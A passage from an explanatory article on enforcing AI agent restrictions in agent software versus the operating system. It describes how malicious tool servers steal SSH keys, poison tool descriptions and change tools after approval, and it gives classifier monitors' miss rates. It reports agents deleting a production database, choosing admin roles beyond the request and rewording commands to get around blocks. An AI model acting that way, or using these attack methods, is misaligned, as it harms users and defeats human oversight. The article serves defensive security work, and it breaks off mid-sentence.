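# Enforcing AI agent restrictions in agent software or in the operating system, and how malicious tool servers get past the first

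## What is an agent restriction, and where can it be enforced?

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command, searching the web or changing a database. An agent restriction limits those actions, for example by specifying which files the agent may read or change, or which network addresses it may contact.

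A restriction has no effect unless software enforces it, and there are two main places to do that. The agent software can check each request from the model before passing it on. The operating system, which controls the machine's files, memory and network connections, can instead limit the programs that carry out the requests. The two methods restrict different programs, which matters once the agent relies on tools that somebody else wrote. A user may not notice the difference, since either method can refuse the model's request for a forbidden file.

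### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The host application turns some of that text into actions, connects to tools and asks the user for consent. It sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. In the Model Context Protocol documentation, for example, a call to a weather tool consists of the tool's name, a location (San Francisco) and a choice of units. The host passes the call to the tool, adds the result to the text that the model reads, and runs the model again. This loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or when the host stops it, for instance after a timeout.

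*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with an agent that writes documentation for source code. The agent uses two tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent. A filesystem server has tools for reading and writing files, and a fetch server has one for retrieving web pages. The model requests source files, perhaps looks up an unfamiliar library on the web, and then calls the write tool with the finished text.

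Suppose this agent runs on a developer's laptop that also holds an SSH key, a secret file that lets anyone who has it log in to other computers. The developer wants the agent to read the project's code, write one README file, and fetch pages from one documentation site. The agent doesn't need the SSH key or any other website to do this.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Both servers in the example use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to external tools and data. Before it, developers wrote a separate integration for each pairing of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the roles of host, client and server. The host is the agent software. It creates a client inside itself for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The code editor Visual Studio Code therefore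 contains two clients when it acts as a host connected to two servers. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. A server is supposed to receive only the context it needs and to be unable to see into other servers.

The host requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns a name, a description and an argument format for each tool. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model, so the model reads descriptions that each server's author wrote. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the call to the server that provides it.

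In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server cannot start a request. If it needs more from the user or the model, it has to ask in its reply to a client request. Each request also stands alone, because the new version dropped the opening handshake, so every request now carries its own protocol version and client identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every exchange within the protocol therefore begins on the host's side, which makes the host, or a proxy just outside it, an obvious place to put a check.

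The protocol does not perform that check. Bühler and colleagues point out that it defines messages and roles and leaves policy and consent to the engineers who build the host.

Where a server runs makes a large difference to what it can reach. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports, the channels that carry messages, defines two standard ones. Under the first, called stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The two then exchange lines of text: the server reads messages from its standard input and writes replies to its standard output, the basic text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under the second, Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to the server's address, which can be anywhere on the internet. The protocol's documentation pairs a filesystem server that the Claude Desktop application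 launches locally with the server of Sentry, an error-tracking company, which runs on Sentry's own platform. (A local server can use HTTP too, so the transport is only a rough guide to the location.)

A remote server runs no program on the developer's laptop, so it cannot open the SSH key by itself. It can misuse whatever the host sends it, and the developer's operating system cannot control what the remote machine does with that data. A local server runs on the laptop, so it can open the key itself, but the operating system can control what it does with the data.

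### Processes, rights and system calls

A process is a running program. It has its own memory and runs under a user account, normally that of whoever started it. A process can perform any computation within its own memory, but it cannot operate the disk or the network card directly. To open a file or connect to a network address, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error.

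The hardware makes this arrangement hard to avoid. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the scheme in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A bit in the processor records whether the running program has privileged status, and only the supervisor, the forerunner of today's kernel, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can switch it on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. The program can therefore call on the supervisor's powers but cannot take them over.

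When one process starts another, the child normally inherits the parent's account and its rights. The developer starts the host application, so the host can open any file the developer can. The host starts the filesystem and fetch servers, so they can too. Bühler and colleagues report that many MCP servers run with the agent's operating-system privileges and no isolation. If the fetch server tries to open the SSH key, the kernel compares the account that owns the file with the account the process runs under. The two match, so the kernel opens the file. Ordinary file permissions were designed to separate people sharing a machine, and they do little to keep a user's own programs away from that user's files.

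The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious stdio server already has arbitrary code execution "by virtue of being run", and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A sandbox here means a set of operating-system limits on the files, network and other resources that a process and its children can reach. The host can start and kill the server's process. While the server is running, the host can choose what messages to send it, but can't control its system calls through the text channel.

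### Two places for a check

In middleware enforcement, the agent software, or a proxy between the agent and its tools, checks permissions on the requests that pass through it. The check happens between the model and the tool, and can use the tool's name and arguments, and possibly the whole conversation that led to the call.

In OS-level enforcement, the operating system, a container or a virtual machine limits what a running process can do. (A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the machine's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel.) The check sits between the process and the files or network connections it requests, and has no information about the reason for a request.

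A single product can enforce restrictions in both the agent software and the operating system. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, describes how Anthropic's coding agent does this. Claude Code checks its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs. Its built-in sandbox relies on the kernel and covers shell commands and every process they start. According to the guide, the sandbox does not cover Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which is a separate way to read the same files.

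For the documentation agent, the developer's wishes translate into the two forms roughly as follows.

| What the developer allows | Middleware enforcement | OS-level enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | The host forwards a read call only if its path lies in the project folder | The filesystem server's process can open only the project folder |
| Write one README | The host forwards a write call only if its path is the README | The same process can write to the README and to no other file |
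| Fetch from one documentation site | The host forwards a fetch call only if its address is on that site | The fetch server's process can connect only to that site, and can open none of the developer's files |

The rules in the middle column govern calls, and those in the right-hand column govern processes. If both servers do exactly what each call requests, the two columns have almost the same effect. Both put the SSH key off limits without mentioning it, because each rule lists only what the developer permits. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing protection on permissions in this way. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something useful, so somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed.

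### What a check has to satisfy

Computer scientists worked out the requirements for such a check well before AI agents existed. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's findings. The panel was concerned about malicious users, who have legitimate access to the computer and can write and run programs to get at other people's data. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

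1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the mechanism protects nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and have to be as tamper-proof and as thoroughly verified as the check itself.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

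The second requirement implies that exempting a program from the check means trusting it as much as the check itself. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program relied on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

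Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation, which means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, since the authority behind it may have changed. They also explained why a protection mechanism should be small. An error that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, because people do not normally try such paths. The documentation agent could produce good READMEs for a year without anyone learning whether its fetch server can read the SSH key.

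Anderson thought that a check inside an application could meet this standard under certain conditions. A database query system could do its own checking if it checked every reference to the data and its users could only run queries, not write general programs. He added that one would also have to trust whoever built the query system and the software beneath it. The model in the documentation agent is much like a user of that query system. It can act only by requesting tool calls, all of which go through the host, and a well-built host can check each one. A local tool server is more like Anderson's malicious user with programming access, because it is a program that makes its own system calls, and those calls reach the kernel without passing through the host's check. Middleware enforcement can therefore be complete for the model, but not for a local server unless something else confines the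 server.

The kernel does sit on that path, so OS-level enforcement comes much closer to being always invoked, but it is further from being small. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and would fail Anderson's third requirement more badly than the Honeywell system did. The kernel's position also doesn't help unless someone gives it a narrower rule than "whatever the developer may open".

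### Three things that may be untrustworthy

Discussions of agent security often run together three sources of trouble that call for different checks.

The model can misjudge an action even when no attacker is involved. Bühler and colleagues cite an incident at Replit, a software-development platform, in which a coding agent with access to a live production database deleted it during a code freeze. They attribute the deletion to confusion over empty inputs. The documentation agent might likewise overwrite a source file that it mistook for an old README.

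Another is the text that the model reads. Web pages, source files and tool results enter the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, and models do not reliably keep them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it, to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions. A page on the documentation site could carry such text even if the host, both servers and the model's makers were honest.

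The last is the tool server's code. Bühler and colleagues discuss a server that poses as a Google Maps tool. Its tool descriptions look harmless, but its code sends place lookups to an address that does not belong to Google. This happens even though the model makes no mistake, nobody has injected any text, the user has approved a harmless-looking call, and the host has forwarded it correctly.

A mistaken or hijacked model acts through tool calls, which the host has a chance to refuse, but hostile code in a server can run without one. If the fetch server contains code that reads the SSH key at startup, that code runs before the model has requested anything. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that clients launch local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, and warn users that these servers run with the client's privileges.

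The categories can also overlap in a single attack. Whoever writes a hostile server controls its tool descriptions as well as its code, and can put injected instructions in a description (tool poisoning) or alter a tool after the user has approved it (a rug pull). A poisoned description works through the model and may lead it to call a different, benign server. The filesystem server would then open a file at the model's request, as designed, and the hostile server would have caused the access without touching the file itself.

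## How does a permission check in agent software work?

Suppose the documentation agent has drafted its README, and the model generates a call to the filesystem server's write tool with the file's path and the new text as arguments. Several checks can run before the file on disk changes. Claude Code has most of them, so it is a convenient example.

### From the model's request to the tool

Permission rules are the simplest check. An allow rule lets a matching call run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the host ask first, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so if a developer denies every command of a program, allowing one harmless command of that program has no effect. A deny rule that names a whole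 tool takes effect before the model can attempt a call, because Claude Code leaves that tool out of what it sends to the model.

The host applies these rules in ordinary code. Developers also write restrictions in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the model, but these only influence what the model requests. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined what share of the security rules in such files the built-in controls could express. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, and human annotators' labels suggest it is lower. Some rules in these files, such as "never commit secrets", concern content, which permission patterns don't inspect.

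A hook can fill part of that gap. It is a script that the user writes and the host runs before a call, so it can apply any test the user can program. In Claude Code, a hook can block the call, force a prompt or skip the prompt, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. In its settings files, Claude Code accepts rules that name a tool on an MCP server but skips rules about that tool's arguments. The developer of the documentation agent could therefore allow or deny the write tool in the settings, but would need a hook to check whether the path is the README's.

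If neither rules nor hooks decide whether a call may run, the user decides in Claude Code's Manual mode, and a second language model, the classifier, decides in auto mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reviews calls. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder proceed without review. Shell commands, web fetches and calls to external tools go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the classifier reviews it again, reasoning step by step.

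The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions, and removes the agent's own prose because it might lead the classifier to a bad decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, they let through about nine, or 17%, which is a rough figure because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a different test, in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had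 strengthened it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. A call to an MCP tool always needs approval if the tool's author has labelled it destructive, but that label is useful only if the author is honest.

When a call reaches the user, the host displays an approval prompt. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows the command with a short description, and the user can approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse it. The second option saves an allow rule that also applies to later sessions in the same code repository.

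Finally, middleware can run outside the host as an MCP gateway, a proxy that the host connects to as if it were a tool server. The gateway inspects each message and relays the permitted ones to the real server. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system that can run this way. The user changes two addresses in the agent's configuration and needs no access to the agent's code. But the gateway can't check tools that the host runs internally, such as a coding agent's built-in file and shell tools, because they don't send MCP messages. Shi and colleagues therefore also offer Progent as a library that developers put inside the host, where it can check those tools too.

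### A policy language in detail

Progent has a small language for writing permissions. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids calls, and gives conditions on the arguments. Conditions can compare values, test membership of a list or match a text pattern. In a lightly simplified form of the paper's notation, a policy for the documentation agent could look like this:

```
allow  read_file   when { path match "^/project/" }
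allow  write_file  when { path == "/project/README.md" }
allow  fetch       when { url match "^https://docs\.example\.org/" }
forbid read_file   when { path match "\.env$" },
       fallback return "This file holds passwords. Continue without it."
```

The sign ^ marks the start of the text and $ marks its end, so the opening rule allows the agent to read any path that begins with the project folder. (This assumes that the host has already converted the path to its full, standard form.)

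For each call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules. It then checks the call's arguments against each rule in order and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If none holds, it blocks the call. A request for the SSH key fails because no rule covers it. A request for the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords, matches both an allow rule and a forbid rule, and Progent blocks it because the forbid rule comes first. Depending on the fallback, Progent then stops the agent, asks the user, or returns a message so that the model can continue the task. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

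Each task needs its own policy. Progent has a language model draft it from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The policy may need to change later. For example, the project's source files might refer to an API manual on a second website, and the model might propose allowing fetches from that site, but an injected instruction could lead to the same proposal.

Progent compares the old policy with the new one instead of trying to work out the motive for the change. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing that P blocks. Otherwise it is an expansion. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. Any fetch from the second website is such a call,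 so that update needs approval. If the update had limited the agent to one section of the original site, the solver would have found no such call, and Progent would have applied the change automatically. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, meaning that between approvals the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink.

Progent was tested mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in the tools' results. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed its legitimate tasks about as often as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of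 useful tools.

These experiments approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. That makes the 1.0% attack success rate more impressive, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to it, because nobody refused an expansion. The improvement came from blocking by default and from the quality of the drafts. The initial policy alone, without updates, had already reduced attack success to 2.5%. Attacks designed to make the policy-writing model permit the attacker's tool raised the success rate only slightly.

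When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so there was little to review. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, for example one who would never approve money transfers to arbitrary recipients.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assessed an earlier version of Progent and objected that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that injected text might cause an update that loosens a policy. The solver guards against such loosening if the person who approves expansions is careful. It can't check whether the original policy was right, because it only compares one policy with another.

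### What agent software knows and a kernel does not

The best argument for middleware enforcement is that many sensible restrictions can only be stated in terms of tool calls. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to email only the customer who wrote in. In Progent's language, this is one allow rule for the email tool, with the customer's address as its condition. The kernel receives only a request to open a connection to the mail provider. Messages to every recipient use the same kind of connection, normally encrypted, so the kernel can allow or block the mail provider but can't restrict email to one customer.

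The developer's operating system may also be unable to distinguish between calls that act on another company's machines, such as one that deletes a row from a hosted database and one that reads a row. The agent software has the tool's name and arguments, so it can refuse the deletion and forward the read.

Middleware can also use facts learned during the task. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to follow a to-do list in an email. The list requires posting a summary to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent has looked up the account name, Progent narrows the policy so that Slack messages can go only to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but the call fails because the policy has no rule that allows sending email.

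Whether a command is acceptable can depend on what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The deletion would have been fine if the user had named that job. In another case, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says auto mode caught this. A classifier that reads the user's messages can notice such a mismatch, but a kernel can't because it doesn't see those messages.

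Shi and colleagues argue that tool calls are the natural place for a check because all of an agent's external effects occur through them. For an honest file-writing tool this is very nearly true in practice. The call states the path and the text, the tool writes that text to that path, and a host that has checked the arguments has checked the effect. (A check on one call still says little about where its data came from, which is the concern of information-flow control.)

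### Why people approve without reading

The approval prompt is supposed to handle whatever the rules don't cover, but in practice it does this poorly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

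Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers refused only six of those it missed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

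The drop over a session is the best available measurement of habituation, the weakening of a response as the stimulus repeats. The exact figures warrant caution because the testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic also published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, though it still recommends there that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

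Smaller studies also suggest that people often approve permission prompts without considering them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

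People stop reading permission prompts because almost all of them are harmless, so approval is almost always the correct answer. Refusing delays the work immediately, while a mistaken approval often has no visible result. Even careful reading may not help much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it surveyed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files, so even an attentive user had little information to judge it by.

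Many people avoid permission prompts by writing broad allow rules. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, because a command that matched one would never reach the classifier.

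NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises against saving approvals for actions that break the default isolation, because a single legitimate approval could later allow a harmful action. But asking every time produces more prompts, which makes people less likely to read them. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a compromise called ConLeash, which limits each "Always Allow" to a stated boundary, such as a group of files. In the ordinary interface used for comparison, the same button gave unrestricted permission for the whole tool.

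Letting a classifier decide removes most of the interruptions, but users then have to trust judgements they cannot easily inspect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents and found that many systems make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on opaque automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may let risky actions through and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

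### When the call does not describe the effect

Suppose the developer gives the documentation agent a shell tool with permission to run the project's test suite, so that the README's instructions will be correct. The permission rule contains the text of one command, and the host checks only that text. This check reveals very little about what the command will do, because its effect depends on the test suite, which may be thousands of lines of code that import thousands more.

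Middleware therefore works well for a tool whose arguments show what it will do, and badly for a tool that runs other programs. Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and recognises many common variations, but its shell rules still match text, so a differently worded command can run the same program without matching the rule. Anthropic's documentation states that a shell rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules that deny access to a file apply to Claude Code's own file tools and to recognised shell commands that name the file, but not to a script that opens the file directly.

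An honest agent can run into these gaps even without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. Hosts encourage this. For example, Progent's standard refusal message invites the model to try other tools or arguments. If a rule blocks one wording of a command, the model may end up using another that the rule does not cover. Anthropic tries to counter this by instructing the model to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, but this is also only an instruction to the model.

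A classifier can sometimes check more than the text of a command. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the script's contents appear in the agent's tool calls, and Anthropic tells the classifier to evaluate them. But if the agent runs a script that was already in the project, the classifier can't see the code, even if the agent has read it, because Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input to protect against prompt injection.

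Better inspection beforehand would not fully solve the problem, because no general method can predict from a program's code everything it will do. The software consultancy Scott Logic describes rules, classifiers and hooks as stop/go guards, which decide whether a tool may start but do not constrain what it does afterwards.

After approving the test suite, the host starts a subprocess to run it. NVIDIA's red team writes that the application then has "no visibility into or control over the subprocess". The host can still wait for the output or kill the process. But the subprocess has the developer's rights, so it can open the SSH key or connect to any website without producing another tool call for the host to check. It may also be able to change the files in which the host keeps its permission rules, so NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to agent configuration files even when a user would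 approve them.

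## Why does a malicious tool server get past the check?

A legitimate test suite has no reason to open the SSH key. A local tool server has the same permissions as the test suite, but a stranger may have written it. When the developer approves a call to that server, they approve only the request, and the server's code determines what the server then does.

### Requests and effects

Suppose the model requests a page from the documentation site, which the developer has allowed, so the host forwards the call. An honest fetch server downloads the page and returns its text. A malicious one does the same, but it also reads the SSH key and sends it to the attacker. In both cases the host's log contains one permitted call and one ordinary reply. The host never checked the theft against its rules, and the kernel allowed it because the server runs under the developer's account.

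Bühler and colleagues wrote a key-stealing server of this kind to test their defence. When it ran without a sandbox, it sent the private key out.

The argument can be written in one line. Let effects(server) be everything that the server's process does to files, the network and other programs, and let rights(process) be everything that the operating system lets that process do. Then:

effects(server) ⊆ rights(process)

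An honest server does far less than this bound allows. Apart from housekeeping such as writing logs, it does only what the calls it receives describe, and it receives only calls in A(P), the set that policy P allows. The developer can therefore control an honest server by narrowing P. But a hostile server is limited only by rights(process), which does not depend on P. The developer could narrow the fetch rule from the whole site to a single page, or deny every call to the fetch tool, and the server's process could still open the same files.

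Better judgement in the host would not help either. A check that reads only the messages between host and server, whether done by a text pattern, a classifier or an attentive human, has to give the same verdict on two servers that exchange the same messages, as the honest and hostile fetch servers do. The host can refuse to start the server or kill it, which leaves no process with any rights, but it needs evidence other than those messages to make that decision.

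Here, rights(process) includes whatever other programs will do in response to the process's requests. For example, a process without permission to open a database's files may still be able to send queries to the database program, which will open the files for it.

### Code that acts directly

A server's code can act as soon as its process starts, while it answers a call, or between calls. Some hosts let a user install a local server with one click, which makes the host run a command that somebody else wrote. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, required explicit consent before the host runs such a command. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the consent dialog must show the command without truncation.

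This helps if the command itself is harmful, because the user can read the harmful part. It helps much less if the harmful code is inside the server, because the command may just name a package to download and run, and it looks the same whether the package is safe or malicious. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires hosts to get the user's consent before invoking any of them. But code that runs at start-up runs before the user is asked to consent to a call.

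Servers can also label their tools with the protocol's four annotations, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A host might skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only, but a server can put that label on a tool that deletes files, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges in a post on annotations. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and tell clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers.

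The defaults are cautious, so the host should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive. This is sensible, but an honest author's unannotated tool triggers more prompts than a hostile author's tool with false annotations. The post concludes that anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft should use network controls or sandboxing.

Middleware can catch hostile code only before the server launches. The host can scan the package, or start only servers that somebody has vetted. Vetting is worth doing, but scanning is unreliable. In the fake Google Maps server that Bühler and colleagues discuss, the source doesn't contain the attacker's address as readable text, because the code assembles it from numbers when the tool runs. A scanner could flag that trick, but the attacker can choose another. Once the server is running, the host can find out which files it opens only from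 the operating system.

### Descriptions that misdirect the model

A hostile server doesn't need any rights of its own if its tool descriptions can get the model to use another server's. Once this influence is included, the bound gains another term:

everything the server can bring about ⊆ rights(process) ∪ effects of allowed calls to other tools

Middleware rules can't shrink rights(process), but they can shrink the set of allowed calls.

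A poisoned tool can cause harm without running. Researchers at Elastic, a software company, give the example of a tool that returns a daily quotation. Its description contains an instruction to alter payments that the model makes with a different tool. The model reads this instruction while choosing tools, so it may change the payments even if nobody asks for a quotation. Users are unlikely to notice the instruction because hosts often hide tool descriptions from them, as Beretta, Carlock and Pease point out in *MCP Tools*.

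Models have been quite susceptible to malicious tool servers. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may do better, but the paper attributes the result to the model's skill at following instructions, which developers want models to have.

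Bühler and colleagues call it a puppet attack when a description from one server changes how the agent uses another, benign server. Their test set includes a server that tells the time. Its description contains instructions for the model to send cryptocurrency transfers to an address the attacker chose, and a separate wallet server carries them out. Denying the clock server all access to files and the network would not stop the attack, because that server's own process does nothing wrong.

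The host can block this attack because the harmful act is a tool call. A rule that lists permitted recipients would block the transfer, though a rule that only allows the transfer tool would not. Bühler and colleagues also describe a poisoned description that would make the documentation agent empty each source file after reading it and send the contents to an outside website. The developer's middleware rules would stop this attack just as well as the sandbox it is meant to justify, because the host forwards writes only to the README and fetches only from the documentation site.

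Poisoning is harder to stop when the harm lies in the contents of a permitted call. Beretta and colleagues wrote a code-formatting tool with an extra argument for "context", and a description that justified it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, filled the argument with part of its system prompt, a list of its tools and details of the user's project. The user had asked for that tool, and the host sent the data to the server the call was meant for. In another of their examples, the model uses a built-in search tool to find a secret and includes it in an ordinary outgoing message. Hosts often approve built-in search in advance, so the user might be asked to approve only the message.

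To stop such a leak, the host has to track where the data in an argument came from. Acharya and Gupta call the goal data confinement. Every piece of data and every group of servers has a security level, and data may go only to servers cleared for its level, unless somebody explicitly authorises an exception. Tracking is difficult because a model paraphrases, summarises and combines what it reads. Acharya and Gupta therefore label whole messages, and concede that finer tracking through a language model is intractable. Strict enforcement of these labels will also block harmless calls. For instance, once the documentation agent had read private source code, the host might have to treat every later web request as a possible leak.

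Scanning descriptions for instructions is easier than scanning code, because the model must be able to understand the instructions. Beretta and colleagues gave several of their poisoned tools to a language model with a simple prompt, and it flagged them, though they call this a demonstration and not a production-ready defence. Attackers can use invisible characters to hide text from human reviewers, but a host could remove those characters. Attackers can also put the instructions in a tool's results, which don't exist yet when the description is reviewed, so the host would have to scan every reply too.

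A hostile server can also give its tool nearly the same name as a trusted one. Beretta and colleagues describe a file reader that is described as staying within the user's permitted folders but ignores those limits. If the model calls it instead of the trusted reader, the host may apply the trusted reader's allow rule to the hostile one. Middleware can prevent this fairly easily by including the server's identity in every rule.

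### Tools that change after approval

Even a careful review covers a tool only as it was at the time. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call to include an instruction to look for API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to online services. Beretta and colleagues note that such a change may not trigger a new approval.

A Model Context Protocol server can notify the host that its tool list has changed, and since July 2026 the protocol has required a tool list to state how long a client may treat it as fresh. Both features exist to save unnecessary requests, and both rely on the server to supply the information. A hostile server can omit the notification and return a different list the next time the host asks.

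The host can guard against changes to a tool's definition by pinning it. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a cryptographic hash of its name, description and argument format. A hash is a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same one is practically impossible. Before later calls, the host computes the hash again and, if it has changed, blocks the tool until somebody has reviewed the new definition.

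Acharya and Gupta call the corresponding property tool integrity. They describe a session as a trace, a sequence of states linked by MCP operations. In simplified notation, the property requires that for every trace, and for every step i at which the agent calls a tool t:

definition of t at step i = definition of t at approval

They prove that a host can always determine whether this holds, using the hash comparison just described. They estimate that the check would take under 2 milliseconds per call, even if it includes verifying a digital signature. The bigger problem is that honest developers also revise their descriptions, and each revision produces another prompt for people who already approve most prompts. Showing only the words that changed would help.

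As written, the tool integrity property covers only the definition of the tool that the agent is calling. In the puppet attack, the poisoned text is in the clock's description, but the agent calls the wallet's transfer tool, whose definition has not changed. The transfer would therefore satisfy tool integrity even if the clock's description had changed after approval. To catch such a change, the host should compare the whole tool list with the approved version before the model reads any of it. Elsewhere in the paper, Acharya and Gupta make a similar recommendation, that clients verify signed definitions before presenting them to the model.

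A more basic limit is that a tool's definition contains none of the server's code. The fetch tool can keep the same name, description and arguments while a new version of the server begins to steal keys. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge this as an open problem, which they call semantic integrity. In their architecture, each server publishes a signed record with a hash of the tool's definition, its version, the time, and a hash of the other software it depends on. The last hash could reveal that an attacker has altered a library the server uses. But the record has no entry for the server's own code, so a hostile publisher can sign an accurate record for a malicious tool.

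For a local server, the host can do better by pinning the code, which means recording a hash of the entire package and its dependencies and refusing to launch anything else. This would catch a harmful update released by an attacker who has taken over an honest project. A local server's definitions also normally change only when the user installs an update, which gives people a chance to check, but few do, according to *Why MCP security is different*.

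Unchanged code can still behave differently later, because a program can wait for a certain date or download new instructions. And if the server was already malicious when the user approved it, pinning keeps the malicious version in place.

### What a bound on the agent's privileges covers

Acharya and Gupta have another property, privilege boundedness, that looks closer to what the developer needs. It requires that at every point in a session:

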